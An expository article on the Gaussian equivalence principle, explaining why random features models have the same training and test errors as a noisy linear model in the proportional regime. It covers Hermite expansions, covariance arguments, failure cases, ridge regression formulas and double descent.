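# The Gaussian equivalence principle: when a nonlinear model's generalisation error matches that of a noisy linear model

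## What does it mean for a nonlinear model to match a noisy linear one?

The Gaussian equivalence principle concerns models that apply a nonlinear function to their input and then fit a linear rule to the output. When the data set and the model are both large, and the data meet certain conditions, such a model has the same average error as a linear model in which Gaussian noise replaces the nonlinearity. The first proofs for prediction error date from 2019 and 2020. Theorists now use the principle, sometimes as a theorem and sometimes as a working assumption, to calculate how well simple neural networks generalise.

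### Learning from samples

In supervised learning, a training set holds n examples. Each is a pair: an input x, which is a list of d numbers, and a label y. The label is a number in regression and one of two classes, +1 or −1, in classification. A large family of methods turns each input into p features, φ(x), and predicts with a weighted sum of them, θ·φ(x). The weights θ, which together make up the readout, are the ones that minimise

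(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, θ·φ(xᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

The loss ℓ measures how far a prediction lies from its label, and the term with λ penalises large weights. With the squared loss this is ridge regression, which has an explicit solution through a matrix inverse. Classification more often uses the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y θ·φ(x))), for which the minimiser has no explicit formula.

The training error is the value of that minimum. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, include the penalty in the training error. The convention is common in this literature and easy to forget when comparing curves. The test error, or generalisation error, is the average error on examples not used in the fit.

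To calculate a test error exactly, theorists need to know how the labels are generated, so they choose the rule themselves. In this teacher-student setting, the chosen rule is the teacher, and the model fitted to the examples it labels is the student. Hu and Lu use the standard version, in which the d coordinates of x are independent standard Gaussians. The input is therefore isotropic, meaning that no direction has more variance than any other. The label is y = f(ξ·x) for a fixed direction ξ and some function f. Such a target is called single-index because the label depends on the input only through its projection on one direction. If f is the identity, this is a noiseless linear regression problem. If f is the sign function, a flat boundary through the origin separates the two classes.

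### The random features model

Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht introduced random features in 2007 as a cheap approximation to kernel methods, which predict by comparing inputs pair by pair through a similarity function. The features are

φ(x) = σ(Wx),

where W is a p × d matrix of random numbers and the activation σ is a fixed nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, max(u, 0), that acts on each of the p entries separately. The matrix W stays as it was at the start, and only the readout θ depends on the data. In neural-network terms this is a two-layer network with a frozen first layer. Fitting it is no harder than fitting a linear model, yet its prediction is a nonlinear function of x.

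The usual scaling gives the entries of W variance 1/d, so each row has length close to one. For a Gaussian input x, every entry of Wx is then close to a standard Gaussian variable. But the p entries are not independent, since they are all computed from the same d numbers, and this dependence makes the model hard to analyse.

In classical statistics, the number of samples grows while the number of parameters stays fixed, and the error of a sensible estimator shrinks towards the best value the model allows. The equivalence instead applies in the proportional regime, where n, p and d go to infinity while the ratios n/d and p/d stay constant. The number of samples per parameter then stays constant too, so the error settles at a value that depends on these ratios. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) defend this limit in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* on the grounds that network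 width and data size are often comparable in practice.

### Three numbers that describe an activation

Any reasonable activation splits into a constant, a linear part and a remainder. The tool for this is the Hermite expansion. Let G be a standard Gaussian variable, and take the polynomials He₀(u) = 1, He₁(u) = u, He₂(u) = (u² − 1)/√2 and so on, one for each degree. Under the Gaussian distribution they behave like perpendicular unit vectors: E[Heⱼ(G)Heₖ(G)] equals 1 when j = k and 0 otherwise. Every activation for which E[σ(G)²] is finite then has the expansion

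σ(u) = μ0 + μ1u + μ2He₂(u) + μ3He₃(u) + …, with μk = E[σ(G)Heₖ(G)],

and, as with perpendicular vectors, the squares of the coefficients add up to the squared length, E[σ(G)²]. The equivalence needs only the first two coefficients and the total size of the rest:

- μ0 = E[σ(G)]
- μ1 = E[Gσ(G)]
- μ★² = E[σ(G)²] − μ0² − μ1² = μ2² + μ3² + …

For the ReLU, the mean μ0 is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The coefficient μ1 is the average of G·max(G, 0), which is G² when G is positive and zero otherwise, so μ1 is half of E[G²], or 0.5. By the same reasoning, E[σ(G)²] is also 0.5. Then μ★² = E[σ(G)²] − μ0² − μ1² ≈ 0.5 − 0.159 − 0.25 ≈ 0.091, so μ★ is about 0.301.

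The three squares sum to 0.5 by the definition of μ★², so checking its value requires computing the higher coefficients separately. The quadratic coefficient contributes 1/(4π) ≈ 0.080 to μ★², which accounts for most of the ReLU's nonlinearity, and the degree-four coefficient contributes about 0.007. Every odd coefficient above the first is zero, because the ReLU equals u/2 + |u|/2 and |u|/2 is even. The remaining even terms contribute about 0.004.

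| Activation | μ0 | μ1 | μ★² | E[σ(G)²] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.399 | 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.5 |
| tanh | 0 | 0.606 | 0.027 | 0.394 |
| sign | 0 | 0.798 | 0.363 | 1 |

Odd activations, such as tanh and the sign function, satisfy σ(−u) = −σ(u), so their positive and negative values cancel and μ0 = 0. By this measure, tanh is close to linear and the sign function is far from it.

### The two models side by side

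The noisy linear model keeps the constant and linear parts of the activation and replaces the remainder with independent Gaussian noise of the same variance.

| | Random features model | Noisy linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Features of x | σ(Wx) | μ0**1** + μ1Wx + μ★z |
| Prediction | θ·σ(Wx) | θ·(μ0**1** + μ1Wx + μ★z) |
| Dependence on x | nonlinear | linear, plus noise |
| Same x twice | same prediction | different predictions, since z is new |

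Here **1** is a vector of p ones and z is a vector of p independent standard Gaussians, drawn anew for every training example and every test input. The two models share the same matrix W, inputs, labels, loss and penalty, but are fitted separately.

Gaussian equivalence means that, in the proportional regime, the training errors of the two models converge to the same limit, and so do their test errors. Hu and Lu proved this for a broad class of convex losses, with Gaussian inputs and smooth odd activations. The equivalence covers only these two averages, and the models differ in many other ways.

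The individual features of the two models differ. If one entry of Wx is −1, the ReLU feature is 0, but its noisy linear counterpart is 0.399 − 0.5 + 0.301z, a random number centred on −0.101, a negative value that a ReLU can never output. The fitted weights differ too. Hu and Lu stress that each error involves its own optimal θ, which is part of why the proof is difficult. The fitted functions also disagree on individual inputs, because the noisy linear model's prediction at a given x is random. Hu and Lu liken this to other large random systems, whose macroscopic behaviour depends on a few parameters and not on microscopic detail. Here the parameters are the means and covariances of the features, which nearly coincide for the two models.

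When averaged over a fresh z, the squared test error of the noisy linear model is the squared error of its linear part plus μ★²‖θ‖². The noise therefore acts like a ridge penalty, adding more error for large weights when μ★ is larger. *Optimal Activation Functions for the Random Features Regression Model* (2022) relates the tuning of μ★ to an implicit ridge regularisation. *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers* (2019) points out that the noisy linear model could also be used as a statistical method in its own right.

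The noisy linear model is a special case of the equivalent Gaussian model. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines this model for any feature map and any target by jointly replacing the features and the target signal with Gaussian variables that have the same means and covariances. For random features, isotropic Gaussian inputs and the proportional regime, the second-moment matrix of σ(Wx) simplifies to μ0²**11**ᵀ + μ1²WWᵀ + μ★²I, where I is the identity matrix, up to errors that do not matter in the limit. This is exactly the second-moment matrix of the noisy linear features. With other inputs or growth rates, the equivalent Gaussian model still exists but need not take this form.

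"Gaussian equivalence" also refers to related claims. Kanazawa (2026), in *Widely Linear Gaussian Equivalence for Complex Random Features*, distinguishes a claim about spectra (the eigenvalues of the feature matrix match), a claim about training and test errors, and a claim about low-dimensional projections of the features. These claims are not interchangeable. Hu and Lu note that, outside ridge regression, the errors are not simple functions of the feature matrix's singular values and vectors, so matching spectra do not establish that the errors match.

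### A simulation with 200 dimensions

Hu and Lu proved their theorem in the limit of large dimensions, but their simulations agreed closely with it at moderate sizes. They used d = 200 and n = 600, varied p, and averaged over 100 independent trials. One experiment was a regression with ReLU features, a linear teacher, the squared loss and a ridge penalty. The other was a classification with tanh features, a sign teacher and the logistic loss. In both, the training and test errors of the random features model were very close to those of the noisy linear model. The errors also matched the theoretical curves that Dhifallah and Lu (2020) had calculated for the Gaussian model in *A Precise Performance Analysis of Learning with Random Features*.

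Hu and Lu's theorem does not cover the regression experiment, because the ReLU is neither odd nor smooth. They call this restriction a limitation of their current results and expect the equivalence to hold more widely, and the simulation supports that expectation.

Dhifallah and Lu ran a similar simulation at d = 400 and found that the test error falls as p grows, climbs to a peak, then falls again, a shape known as double descent. The peak occurs where the training error reaches zero, which was at p/n = 1 in a regression with ReLU features and at about p/n = 0.4 in a classification with sign features. In both cases, the theoretical curves for the Gaussian model followed the simulated errors of the nonlinear one, even though a rough approximation could easily miss a curve of this shape.

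Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, instead simulated the Gaussian model, with μ1 and μ★ set to the ReLU values, at d = 100 and n = 300. Its test errors matched the formula they had derived for nonlinear random features. All of these experiments use Gaussian inputs and a single-index teacher, the setting most favourable to the equivalence. They are good evidence that a few hundred dimensions are enough in that setting, but they don't test other kinds of data.

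### Exact curves, and a ceiling

The equivalence makes the generalisation error easier to calculate. Several techniques work only on Gaussian vectors, including comparison inequalities that replace a hard random optimisation problem with an easier one that has the same optimum. These techniques do not apply directly to the features σ(Wx), which are not Gaussian, but they do apply to the noisy linear model. Dhifallah and Lu used them to reduce the fitting problem, with its p unknown weights and random data, to a deterministic optimisation over four numbers for a general family of convex losses. At the time, the equivalence was still a conjecture for most losses. Mei and Montanari had obtained exact ridge regression curves by a direct random matrix argument, and noticed only when they examined the proof that a Gaussian model would have given the same answer. The equivalence also implies that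 two activations with the same μ0, μ1 and μ★ have the same error curves.

The equivalence also means that the nonlinearity does not help the model learn the nonlinear part of the target. The noisy linear model depends on x only through the linear term Wx, and the noise z carries no information about the label. The target can be split, as the Hermite expansion split the activation, into a constant, a linear part and a remainder. Ba and colleagues show that, in the proportional regime, ridge regression on random features has a test error at least as large as the mean square of the remainder, whatever the penalty λ. The same lower bound applies to every linear function of the input.

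Suppose the teacher is a single ReLU unit, y = max(ξ·x, 0), with its mean subtracted. Its variance is 0.341, of which the linear part accounts for 0.25. The model cannot learn the remaining 0.091, even with more features or samples, as long as the numbers of both stay proportional to d.

That floor is the error of the best linear rule, which would take unlimited data to find. A stronger claim is that random features also can't beat ridge regression on the raw inputs, fitted to the same n examples with the right λ. If the target is linear with Gaussian label noise, and its coefficients are treated as random Gaussian numbers (which loses no generality when the inputs are isotropic), this ridge regression is the best possible predictor under squared error. The noisy linear model uses the same examples with extra noise added, so it can at best match ridge regression. The same holds when the target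 has a nonlinear remainder, because that remainder acts as more label noise in the equivalent model.

Demir and Doğan (2024), in *Input-Label Correlation Governs a Linear-to-Nonlinear Transition in Random Features*, also conclude from the earlier literature that, for isotropic data in the proportional regime, random features offer no advantage over classical linear methods, whichever activation is used. But they note that random features often beat linear baselines on real data. They attribute this to real inputs rarely being isotropic, and to the fact that the directions in which inputs vary most can be the ones that predict the label.

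## Why does the nonlinear part of the features act like noise?

Subtract the constant and linear parts from an activation, and what is left is the remainder

r(u) = σ(u) − μ0 − μ1u.

If wⱼ is the j-th row of W, then feature j of an input x equals μ0 + μ1(wⱼ·x) + r(wⱼ·x). The noisy linear model replaces the remainder r(wⱼ·x) with μ★zⱼ, a random number independent of x. This approximation seems strange because the remainder is a deterministic function of the input. For the ReLU it equals |wⱼ·x|/2 − 0.399, so it determines |wⱼ·x| exactly. In the ReLU case, if p is at least 2d − 1 and the weight vectors are in general position, the p remainders together determine the whole input up to its sign.

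The remainders depend on x, so they are not literally independent noise. But recovering x from them requires a nonlinear calculation, and a linear readout can only compute a weighted sum of the features. When p is proportional to d, such a sum can extract almost nothing from the remainders.

### What a weighted sum can extract

Suppose the target is linear, y = v·x for some direction v, and every weight vector has length exactly one. The target then splits into two parts:

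v·x = (v·wⱼ)(wⱼ·x) + e,

where e is Gaussian with mean zero and independent of wⱼ·x. Multiplying by the remainder and averaging gives E[(v·x) r(wⱼ·x)] = (v·wⱼ) E[G r(G)]. The last factor is zero, because r has no linear part left. Each remainder is therefore uncorrelated with every linear function of the input, whatever the dimension.

A quadratic target is different, since the remainder of a ReLU feature does contain quadratic information about x, but there are too few features to use much of it. Once the mean is subtracted, the purely quadratic functions of d variables form a space of dimension d(d+1)/2, which is 5,050 for d = 100. The quadratic parts of 200 features span at most 200 of those dimensions. The features can therefore capture only about 4% of the variance of a quadratic target with no special relation to W, and this share shrinks like 1/d when p grows in proportion to d. It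 stops shrinking only when p is of order d².

### The covariance of two features

The remainders must also look independent of each other, since the noisy linear model gives each feature its own noise. Let w and w′ be weight vectors of length one, with ρ = w·w′. For a standard Gaussian input x, u = w·x and v = w′·x are standard Gaussians with correlation ρ.

The Hermite polynomials make the covariance of σ(u) and σ(v) easy to compute. They have the generating function

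exp(su − s²/2) = Σₖ sᵏ Heₖ(u)/√k!

Multiply this by the same expression in t and v, and take the average. The standard formula for the mean of the exponential of a Gaussian gives exp(stρ), which equals Σₖ (st)ᵏρᵏ/k!. Matching the coefficients of each power of s and t shows that E[Heⱼ(u)Heₖ(v)] equals ρᵏ when j = k and 0 otherwise. Hence

E[σ(u)σ(v)] = μ0² + μ1²ρ + μ2²ρ² + μ3²ρ³ + …

For a feature paired with itself, ρ = 1, so every term contributes its full coefficient. For two different features, ρ is a random number with mean zero and typical size 1/√d, so the higher powers of ρ are almost zero. The table gives the terms for the ReLU at d = 100, where a typical ρ is 0.1.

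| Term | Feature with itself (ρ = 1) | Two different features (ρ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, μ0² | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| Linear, μ1²ρ | 0.25 | 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 |
| Quadratic, μ2²ρ² | 0.080 | 0.080 × 0.01 = 0.0008 |
| Degree 4 and above | 0.011 | less than 0.000001 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.185 |

The ReLU covariance also has a closed form, (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ))/(2π), which equals 0.18495 at ρ = 0.1. The sum of the constant, linear and quadratic terms matches this value to five decimal places.

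The linear parts of two such features have correlation 0.1, while their remainders have correlation 0.0008/0.091, or about 0.009. Mei and Montanari use this weak correlation as a heuristic argument for the equivalence. After division by μ★, each remainder has mean zero, variance one and a correlation of order 1/d with the others, so it is "not unreasonable" to expect them to behave independently.

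The noise must also be independent from one example to the next. If we fix two inputs x and x′ of length √d and average over a random weight vector instead, we get the same series, with ρ now equal to x·x′/d. Independent inputs are nearly perpendicular in high dimension, so ρ is close to zero and their remainders are nearly uncorrelated. If an input is repeated, ρ is 1 and the remainder is identical. A training set full of duplicates or near-copies would therefore not fit the noisy linear model, which adds independent noise to each copy.

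### From single entries to the whole matrix

Small covariances between features can still add up to a noticeable change in the variance of a score θ·φ(x), because there are about p²/2 of them. If two feature covariance matrices differ by a matrix D, the variances of the score differ by θᵀDθ. The size of this difference is at most ‖θ‖² times the operator norm of D, which is its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. For example, if every entry of D is 1/d, its operator norm is p/d, which does not shrink when p and d grow together.

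By the series above, the second-moment matrix of the features is a sum over k. The k-th term is μk² times the matrix obtained by raising each entry of WWᵀ to the k-th power. Each of these matrices has ones on its diagonal and off-diagonal entries of size d^(−k/2), whose effect depends on k.

- **k = 1.** The entries are of size 1/√d and have random signs. The off-diagonal part of such a p × p matrix has eigenvalues of order √p/√d. This stays of order one, so the linear term survives as μ1²WWᵀ.
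- **k = 2.** The entries ρ² are all positive, with average 1/d. They contain a rank-one piece **11**ᵀ/d, whose eigenvalue is p/d. After its removal, the other off-diagonal entries fluctuate around zero with size √2/d, and their largest eigenvalue is about 2√2·√p/d, which shrinks like 1/√d. Only the identity remains.
- **k ≥ 3.** The square root of the sum of all squared off-diagonal entries is of order p/d^(k/2), which is at most of order 1/√d. No eigenvalue can exceed it, so the matrix tends to the identity.

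The identity matrices that remain have total weight μ2² + μ3² + …, which is μ★². The second-moment matrix is therefore close to

(μ0² + μ2²/d)**11**ᵀ + μ1²WWᵀ + μ★²I.

The extra μ2²/d only adjusts the constant term. Apart from that, this is the second-moment matrix of the noisy linear features.

For the ReLU with d = 100 and p = 200, the linear term has a largest eigenvalue of about 1.46, and the identity contributes 0.091 in every direction. The rank-one quadratic piece adds 0.16 along the all-ones direction, which is small next to the roughly 32 that the mean of the features already contributes there. The largest real error comes from the quadratic fluctuations, which reach about 0.03 in the worst direction, a third of μ★². At d = 10,000 and p = 20,000 they would reach only 0.003. Their typical effect is smaller, because they raise some eigenvalues and lower others without changing the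 average.

The rank-one piece reflects the length of the input. The quadratic parts of all p features add up to roughly μ2(p/d)(‖x‖² − d)/√2, so when μ2 is positive, as it is for the ReLU, the features rise together when x is longer than usual. The piece disappears when the inputs lie on a sphere, as in Mei and Montanari, because they all have the same length. It also disappears when the activation is odd, as Hu and Lu assume, because μ2 is then zero. Hu and Lu show that the operator norm of the difference between the two covariance matrices is at most 1/√p times a power of log p. Their proof expands the covariance of two features in powers of ρ. Oddness removes the zeroth-order and second-order terms, which leaves errors of about p^(−3/2) per entry. Across all p² entries, these errors give a norm of about 1/√p. The proof also handles rows of W whose lengths are only approximately one.

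### Why two moments can be enough

Matching means and covariances does not make two distributions equal, so some reason is needed for the errors to match. For the squared loss and a fixed readout, the reason is plain algebra:

E[(y − θ·φ)²] = E[y²] − 2θ·E[yφ] + θᵀE[φφᵀ]θ.

The generalisation error depends on the features only through their second moments and their covariance with the label. The nonlinear parts of the features contribute almost nothing to that covariance. For a single-index target whose direction ξ is unrelated to W, the quadratic part of each feature has a covariance of order 1/d with the label. The vector of these p covariances has squared length of order p/d², which goes to zero.

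Other losses depend on the whole distribution of the score. The score is a sum of p terms, θ₁σ(w₁·x) + … + θₚσ(wₚ·x), and if each term is small and the terms are only weakly dependent, the sum is close to Gaussian. The proofs of equivalence rely on this central limit theorem. A Gaussian is determined by its mean and variance, which here depend on the features only through their first two moments.

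The fitted readout complicates the argument because it depends on the training sample, but the features still enter through large sums. When an example is added to the data set, the change in the fit depends mainly on the example's score under the old fit and on a weighted sum of products of its features, which measures how easily the example can move the fit. In high dimension, this sum hardly varies between examples and depends only on the feature covariance.

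The equivalence fails if the readout relies on a single feature. For example, if the activation is a ReLU and θ picks out the first feature, the score is never negative. In the noisy linear model, the same readout gives a score with the same mean and variance, but that score is negative for about 25% of inputs.

The sign activation shows the effect on the error. Let the score be an equally weighted sum of m features with perpendicular weight vectors, scaled to have variance one. Let the teacher's direction also be perpendicular to those vectors, so that the label y, which is +1 or −1, is independent of the score. We can then compare the squared loss with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·score), which support vector machines use.

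| Readout | Mean squared loss | Mean hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 sign feature | 2 | 1 |
| 4 sign features | 2 | 1.063 |
| 16 sign features | 2 | 1.078 |
| Noisy linear model, any number | 2 | 1.083 |

These models have the same squared loss. Their hinge losses differ, but the gap falls from 8% to less than 1% once the readout uses 16 features. Hu and Lu's version of the central limit theorem therefore limits the size of the largest readout weight. In their scaling, a typical weight is of order one, and the largest may grow only like a power of log p. A single-feature readout of the same length has one weight equal to √p. They prove that fitted readouts satisfy the limit with high probability when W is Gaussian. The ridge penalty helps because it penalises one large weight more than many small ones with the same total.

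A different failure occurs when the teacher's direction ξ points along one of the weight vectors. If the label is sign(w₁·x) and the activation is the sign function, the first feature equals the label, so reading it out gives no errors. The same readout in the noisy linear model misclassifies about 21% of inputs. In this case even the second moments disagree. The covariance between the label and the first feature is 1 in the random features model and μ1² ≈ 0.637 in the noisy linear one. A direction chosen without regard to W is almost never this close to a weight vector, and Hu and Lu's proof rules this case out by requiring all the inner products ξ·wⱼ to be small.

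### Why matching eigenvalues were not enough

Theorists knew that the nonlinearity acts like noise on the eigenvalues of the feature matrix before anyone proved a result about prediction error. Pennington and Worah (2017), in *Nonlinear random matrix theory for deep learning*, studied σ(WX), where X is a d × n matrix of Gaussian inputs, W is Gaussian and σ has mean zero. They calculated the averages of powers of the eigenvalues of σ(WX)σ(WX)ᵀ/n by counting certain graphs, and used these averages to derive a fourth-degree equation for the limiting distribution of the eigenvalues.

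The activation enters that equation through only two numbers, η = E[σ(G)²] and ζ = (E[σ′(G)])². Integration by parts gives ζ = μ1², so η − ζ = μ★². When η = ζ, the activation is linear and the eigenvalue distribution reduces to the known one for a product of two Gaussian matrices. When ζ = 0, it is the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which describes a matrix of independent random entries. A ReLU with its mean subtracted and its variance scaled to one lies between these cases, with ζ = 0.733. Pennington and Worah simulated several activations, from a linear function to the absolute value, and the eigenvalue distributions approached the predicted ones as the width grew.

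In 2019, Péché proposed a noisy linear equivalent for Pennington-Worah matrices, and *A traffic approach for profiled Pennington-Worah matrices* (2024) develops the idea. A Pennington-Worah matrix has the same limiting spectrum as the sum of a linear part and an independent matrix with independent entries. The comparison also involves an explicit rank-two matrix, but a correction of such low rank can move only a few eigenvalues and does not change their limiting distribution.

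Pennington and Worah applied their result to learning, but only to the training loss of ridge regression on random labels. Because these labels are unrelated to the inputs, no direction in the data is special, and the average training loss depends only on the eigenvalues. In their simulations, which used randomly chosen degree-five polynomials as activations, the losses closely followed the theoretical curves.

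When the labels depend on the inputs, the test error depends on the singular vectors of the feature matrix as well as its singular values, because the target may line up with strong features or with weak ones. Mei and Montanari note that their calculation needed information about both. They obtained the information about the singular vectors from a larger matrix that combines the features with the inner products between weight vectors and those between inputs.

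The case ζ = 0 shows that the eigenvalues alone don't determine the generalisation error. If the activation is the absolute value, with its mean subtracted and its variance scaled to one, and p = d, Pennington and Worah's result implies that σ(WX) has the same limiting distribution of singular values as the raw inputs X. For a noiseless linear target y = ξ·x, least squares on the raw inputs recovers ξ exactly once n reaches d. But the absolute-value features are the same for x and −x, while the target changes sign, so no readout of these features can do better than predicting zero, however many examples it has.

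## What does the equivalence predict for ridge regression?

With the squared loss and a ridge penalty, the test error has an explicit formula, which Mei and Montanari derived directly for the nonlinear features. By their Theorem 7, the formula also holds for the noisy linear model, and it is easiest to understand through that model.

### The setting

The inputs are uniform on the sphere of radius √d, and the rows of W are uniform on the unit sphere. Each w·x is then nearly a standard Gaussian when d is large. The target is

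f(x) = b + β·x + g(x),

where β is any fixed vector, with squared length F1². The nonlinear part g is itself random. It is an isotropic Gaussian process, which means that its values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian and that the covariance of g(x) and g(x′) depends only on the angle between x and x′. A quadratic form with independent Gaussian coefficients, minus its average over the sphere, is one example. The variance of g is F★², and the labels also carry independent noise of variance τ².

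The readout minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ·σ(Wxᵢ))² + (pλ/d)‖θ‖².

Mei and Montanari measure the test error against f(x), which excludes label noise. The error against noisy test labels is larger by τ².

The theorem requires a fixed λ > 0 while n, p and d grow in proportion. The activation and its derivative may grow at most exponentially, a condition the ReLU satisfies. The coefficients μ0, μ1 and μ★ must all be nonzero, so the theorem as stated excludes odd activations such as tanh. To study a model with no penalty, Mei and Montanari let λ go to zero after the dimensions have gone to infinity. They conjecture that this gives the error of the smallest-norm readout that fits the data exactly, but do not prove that the order of the two limits can be swapped.

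### The formula and the nonlinear part of the target

The test error converges to

F1²·B + (τ² + F★²)·V + F★².

B and V are functions of p/d, n/d, μ1/μ★ and λ/μ★². B is the error on a noiseless linear target of unit size, and V is the error from label noise of unit variance. The constant b does not appear because the features have a nonzero mean, which the readout can use to fit any constant.

F★² appears twice. Its last appearance is the floor from the opening section, since the model never learns g. The other appearance is in the bracket with τ², where g acts as additional label noise during training. This happens because two independent inputs are almost perpendicular. The covariance of g(x) and g(x′) has no linear term in x·x′, since β·x already accounts for the linear part of the target, so it is of order 1/d. To a linear fit, the values of g on the training set therefore look like independent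 random numbers. (With far more data, of order d² examples, the quadratic part of g becomes learnable.)

Let x₁ be the first coordinate of the input, and consider two targets. The first is x₁ with label noise of variance 0.5. The second is x₁ + (x₁² − 1)/2 with no noise, and its quadratic part also has variance 0.5. The predicted error on fresh labels is B + 0.5V + 0.5 for both. Mei and Montanari tested this kind of prediction in simulations with d = 100 and n = 300, using three targets that each had τ² + F★² = 0.5, and the errors agreed with the formula. These simulations are useful because the theorem averages over a random g, whereas a practitioner has one particular function. The prediction can still fail for a particular function if its direction is related to W, as the previous section showed.

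### Very many features

The formula is simplest when p is much larger than n. Ridge regression depends on the features only through inner products between the inputs' feature vectors. Let k(x, x′) be the average, over features, of the product of their values at x and x′. The prediction at x is Σᵢ cᵢ k(x, xᵢ), where c = (K + (n/d)λI)⁻¹y and K is the n × n matrix with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The Hermite series of the previous section gives these products. Leaving out the constant, k(x, x′) is close to μ1² x·x′/d for two different inputs. For an input paired with itself, the remainder contributes another μ★². Hence

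K ≈ μ1²XXᵀ/d + μ★²I,

where X now has one training input per row. The term μ★²I is in exactly the same place as the penalty (n/d)λI. So the predictions are those of ridge regression on the raw inputs, which minimises ‖y − Xb‖² + κd‖b‖² with

κ = (μ★² + (n/d)λ)/μ1².

When λ = 0, κ is still μ★²/μ1², which for the ReLU is 1 − 2/π, or about 0.363, so the nonlinear features act as a built-in ridge penalty. A model with λ = 0 and p > n fits every training label exactly, including the noise, but still predicts like a penalised linear regression. This is possible because the remainder gives each training example a direction in feature space that is almost entirely its own. The readout uses these directions to fit what the linear part misses, and they contribute almost nothing to the prediction on a new input.

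The error of this ridge regression takes a few lines to compute. Montanari (2025), in *Overparametrized models*, a lecture on the linear theory, gives a general recipe that replaces the random problem with a simpler one in which the penalty has an effective value s. If the fit minimises ‖y − Xb‖² + L‖b‖², then s solves

n − L/s = Σᵢ sᵢ/(sᵢ + s),

where the sᵢ are the eigenvalues of the input covariance. Here they all equal 1 and L = κd. Dividing by d gives n/d − κ/s = 1/(1 + s), and the errors are

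- B = (s/(1 + s))² / (1 − D)
- V = D / (1 − D), with D = (d/n)/(1 + s)².

For the ReLU with n/d = 3 and λ = 0, the equation is 3 − 0.363/s = 1/(1 + s), and its positive solution is s ≈ 0.169. Then s/(1 + s) ≈ 0.145 and D ≈ 0.244. This gives B ≈ 0.021/0.756 ≈ 0.028 and V ≈ 0.244/0.756 ≈ 0.322, which match the values from Mei and Montanari's formulas for wide models. With F1² = 1, τ² = 0.5 and a purely linear target, the test error is 0.028 + 0.5 × 0.322 ≈ 0.189. If the 0.5 comes from a nonlinear part of the target instead, the error is 0.689, because it also includes that nonlinear part, which the model cannot learn.

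The built-in penalty is helpful here, as a comparison with other penalties on the raw inputs shows.

| Ridge regression on the raw inputs | κ | B | V | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (least squares) | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Penalty built into ReLU features | 0.363 | 0.028 | 0.322 | 0.189 |
| Best penalty | 0.5 | 0.044 | 0.283 | 0.186 |

The ReLU features get most of the benefit of tuning without being tuned. This is partly luck, because κ depends only on the activation, while the best value depends on the noise.

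### When no penalty is best

For isotropic inputs, the best κ is the noise variance divided by the signal variance. This equals 1/ρ, where ρ = F1²/(τ² + F★²) is the signal-to-noise ratio with the nonlinear part of the target counted as noise. A wide random features model has κ = μ★²/μ1² at λ = 0, and a positive λ raises it. Tuning λ ≥ 0 can therefore reach the best κ only if μ★²/μ1² ≤ 1/ρ.

- If ρ is below μ1²/μ★², the built-in penalty is too weak and some positive λ improves the fit. In the example ρ = 2, and the best λ is about 0.011.
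- If ρ is above μ1²/μ★², the built-in penalty is already too strong and λ = 0 is the best choice.

The critical signal-to-noise ratio is about 2.75 for the ReLU, 13 for tanh and 1.75 for the sign function, so a nearly linear activation such as tanh needs an explicit penalty unless the noise is very low. Mei and Montanari write the critical ratio as a function of n/d as well, but n/d cancels.

Mei and Montanari plot both cases for ReLU features with n/d = 10. The error is lowest at vanishing λ when ρ = 5, and at a positive λ when ρ = 1/10. The ρ = 5 result is one of the paper's better-known ones, because the model does best by fitting noisy labels exactly, which classical statistics warns against. The equivalence helps explain this result, because the model fits the labels exactly in p dimensions but behaves on new inputs like a linear fit with a penalty of the right order.

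Above the critical value, the unpenalised wide model also does worse than ridge regression on the raw inputs. At ρ = 5 and n/d = 3, with F1² = 1, its error is 0.092, against 0.087 for ridge regression with κ = 0.2. Below the critical value, a wide model with a tuned λ matches the best ridge regression exactly. The wide model does not beat the best ridge regression in either case, which is the limit described in the opening section.

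The main theorem defines ζ as μ1²/μ★² in both the preprint and the journal version, but the formulas are correct only with ζ = μ1/μ★. The squared ratio would give 0.214 for the worked example above. The preprint's Proposition 5.2 also reverses its inequalities, which wrongly implies that zero penalty is best when the signal is weak. The abstract, surrounding text and proof give the correct direction, which agrees with the argument about κ.

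### Double descent

With a finite number of features, there are two regimes, p < n and p > n. Mei and Montanari express B and V as ratios of long polynomials, which simplify to short expressions as λ → 0. For any ratio r, let s(r) be the positive solution of r − κ/s = 1/(1 + s) with κ = μ★²/μ1², and let h(r) = s(r)/(1 + s(r)).

With fewer features than samples,

B = h(p/d) · n/(n − p) and V = p/(n − p).

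With more features than samples,

B = B∞ + h(n/d) · n/(p − n) and V = V∞ + n/(p − n),

where B∞ and V∞ are the values for very many features.

When p < n, the fit is ordinary least squares, and the noisy linear model explains both expressions. Its features are μ1Wx plus noise and a constant. Because of the noise, β·x cannot be recovered perfectly from them even with unlimited data, and h(p/d) is the fraction of the variance of β·x that remains unexplained. Least squares with p coefficients and n samples adds p/(n − p) times the unexplained variance to the error. For a noiseless linear target, the unexplained variance is h(p/d)F1², so its total contribution is h(p/d)F1² · (1 + p/(n − p)), which is the formula for B. Label noise contributes only p/(n − p) times its variance, because the test error excludes the noise itself.

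This explains why the error blows up at p = n, even when the labels have no noise. Plain linear regression on all the relevant inputs can explain a noiseless target fully, so it has no peak. Random features always leave part of the target unexplained, because the nonlinear remainder acts as noise in the features.

The table uses the same example as before, with ReLU features, n/d = 3, no penalty, F1² = 1 and τ² = 0.5. Predicting zero for every input would give an error of 1.

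| p/n | B | V | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| 1/2 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 0.9 | 1.63 | 9.00 | 6.13 |
| 1.1 | 1.48 | 10.3 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 1.32 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| very large | 0.028 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

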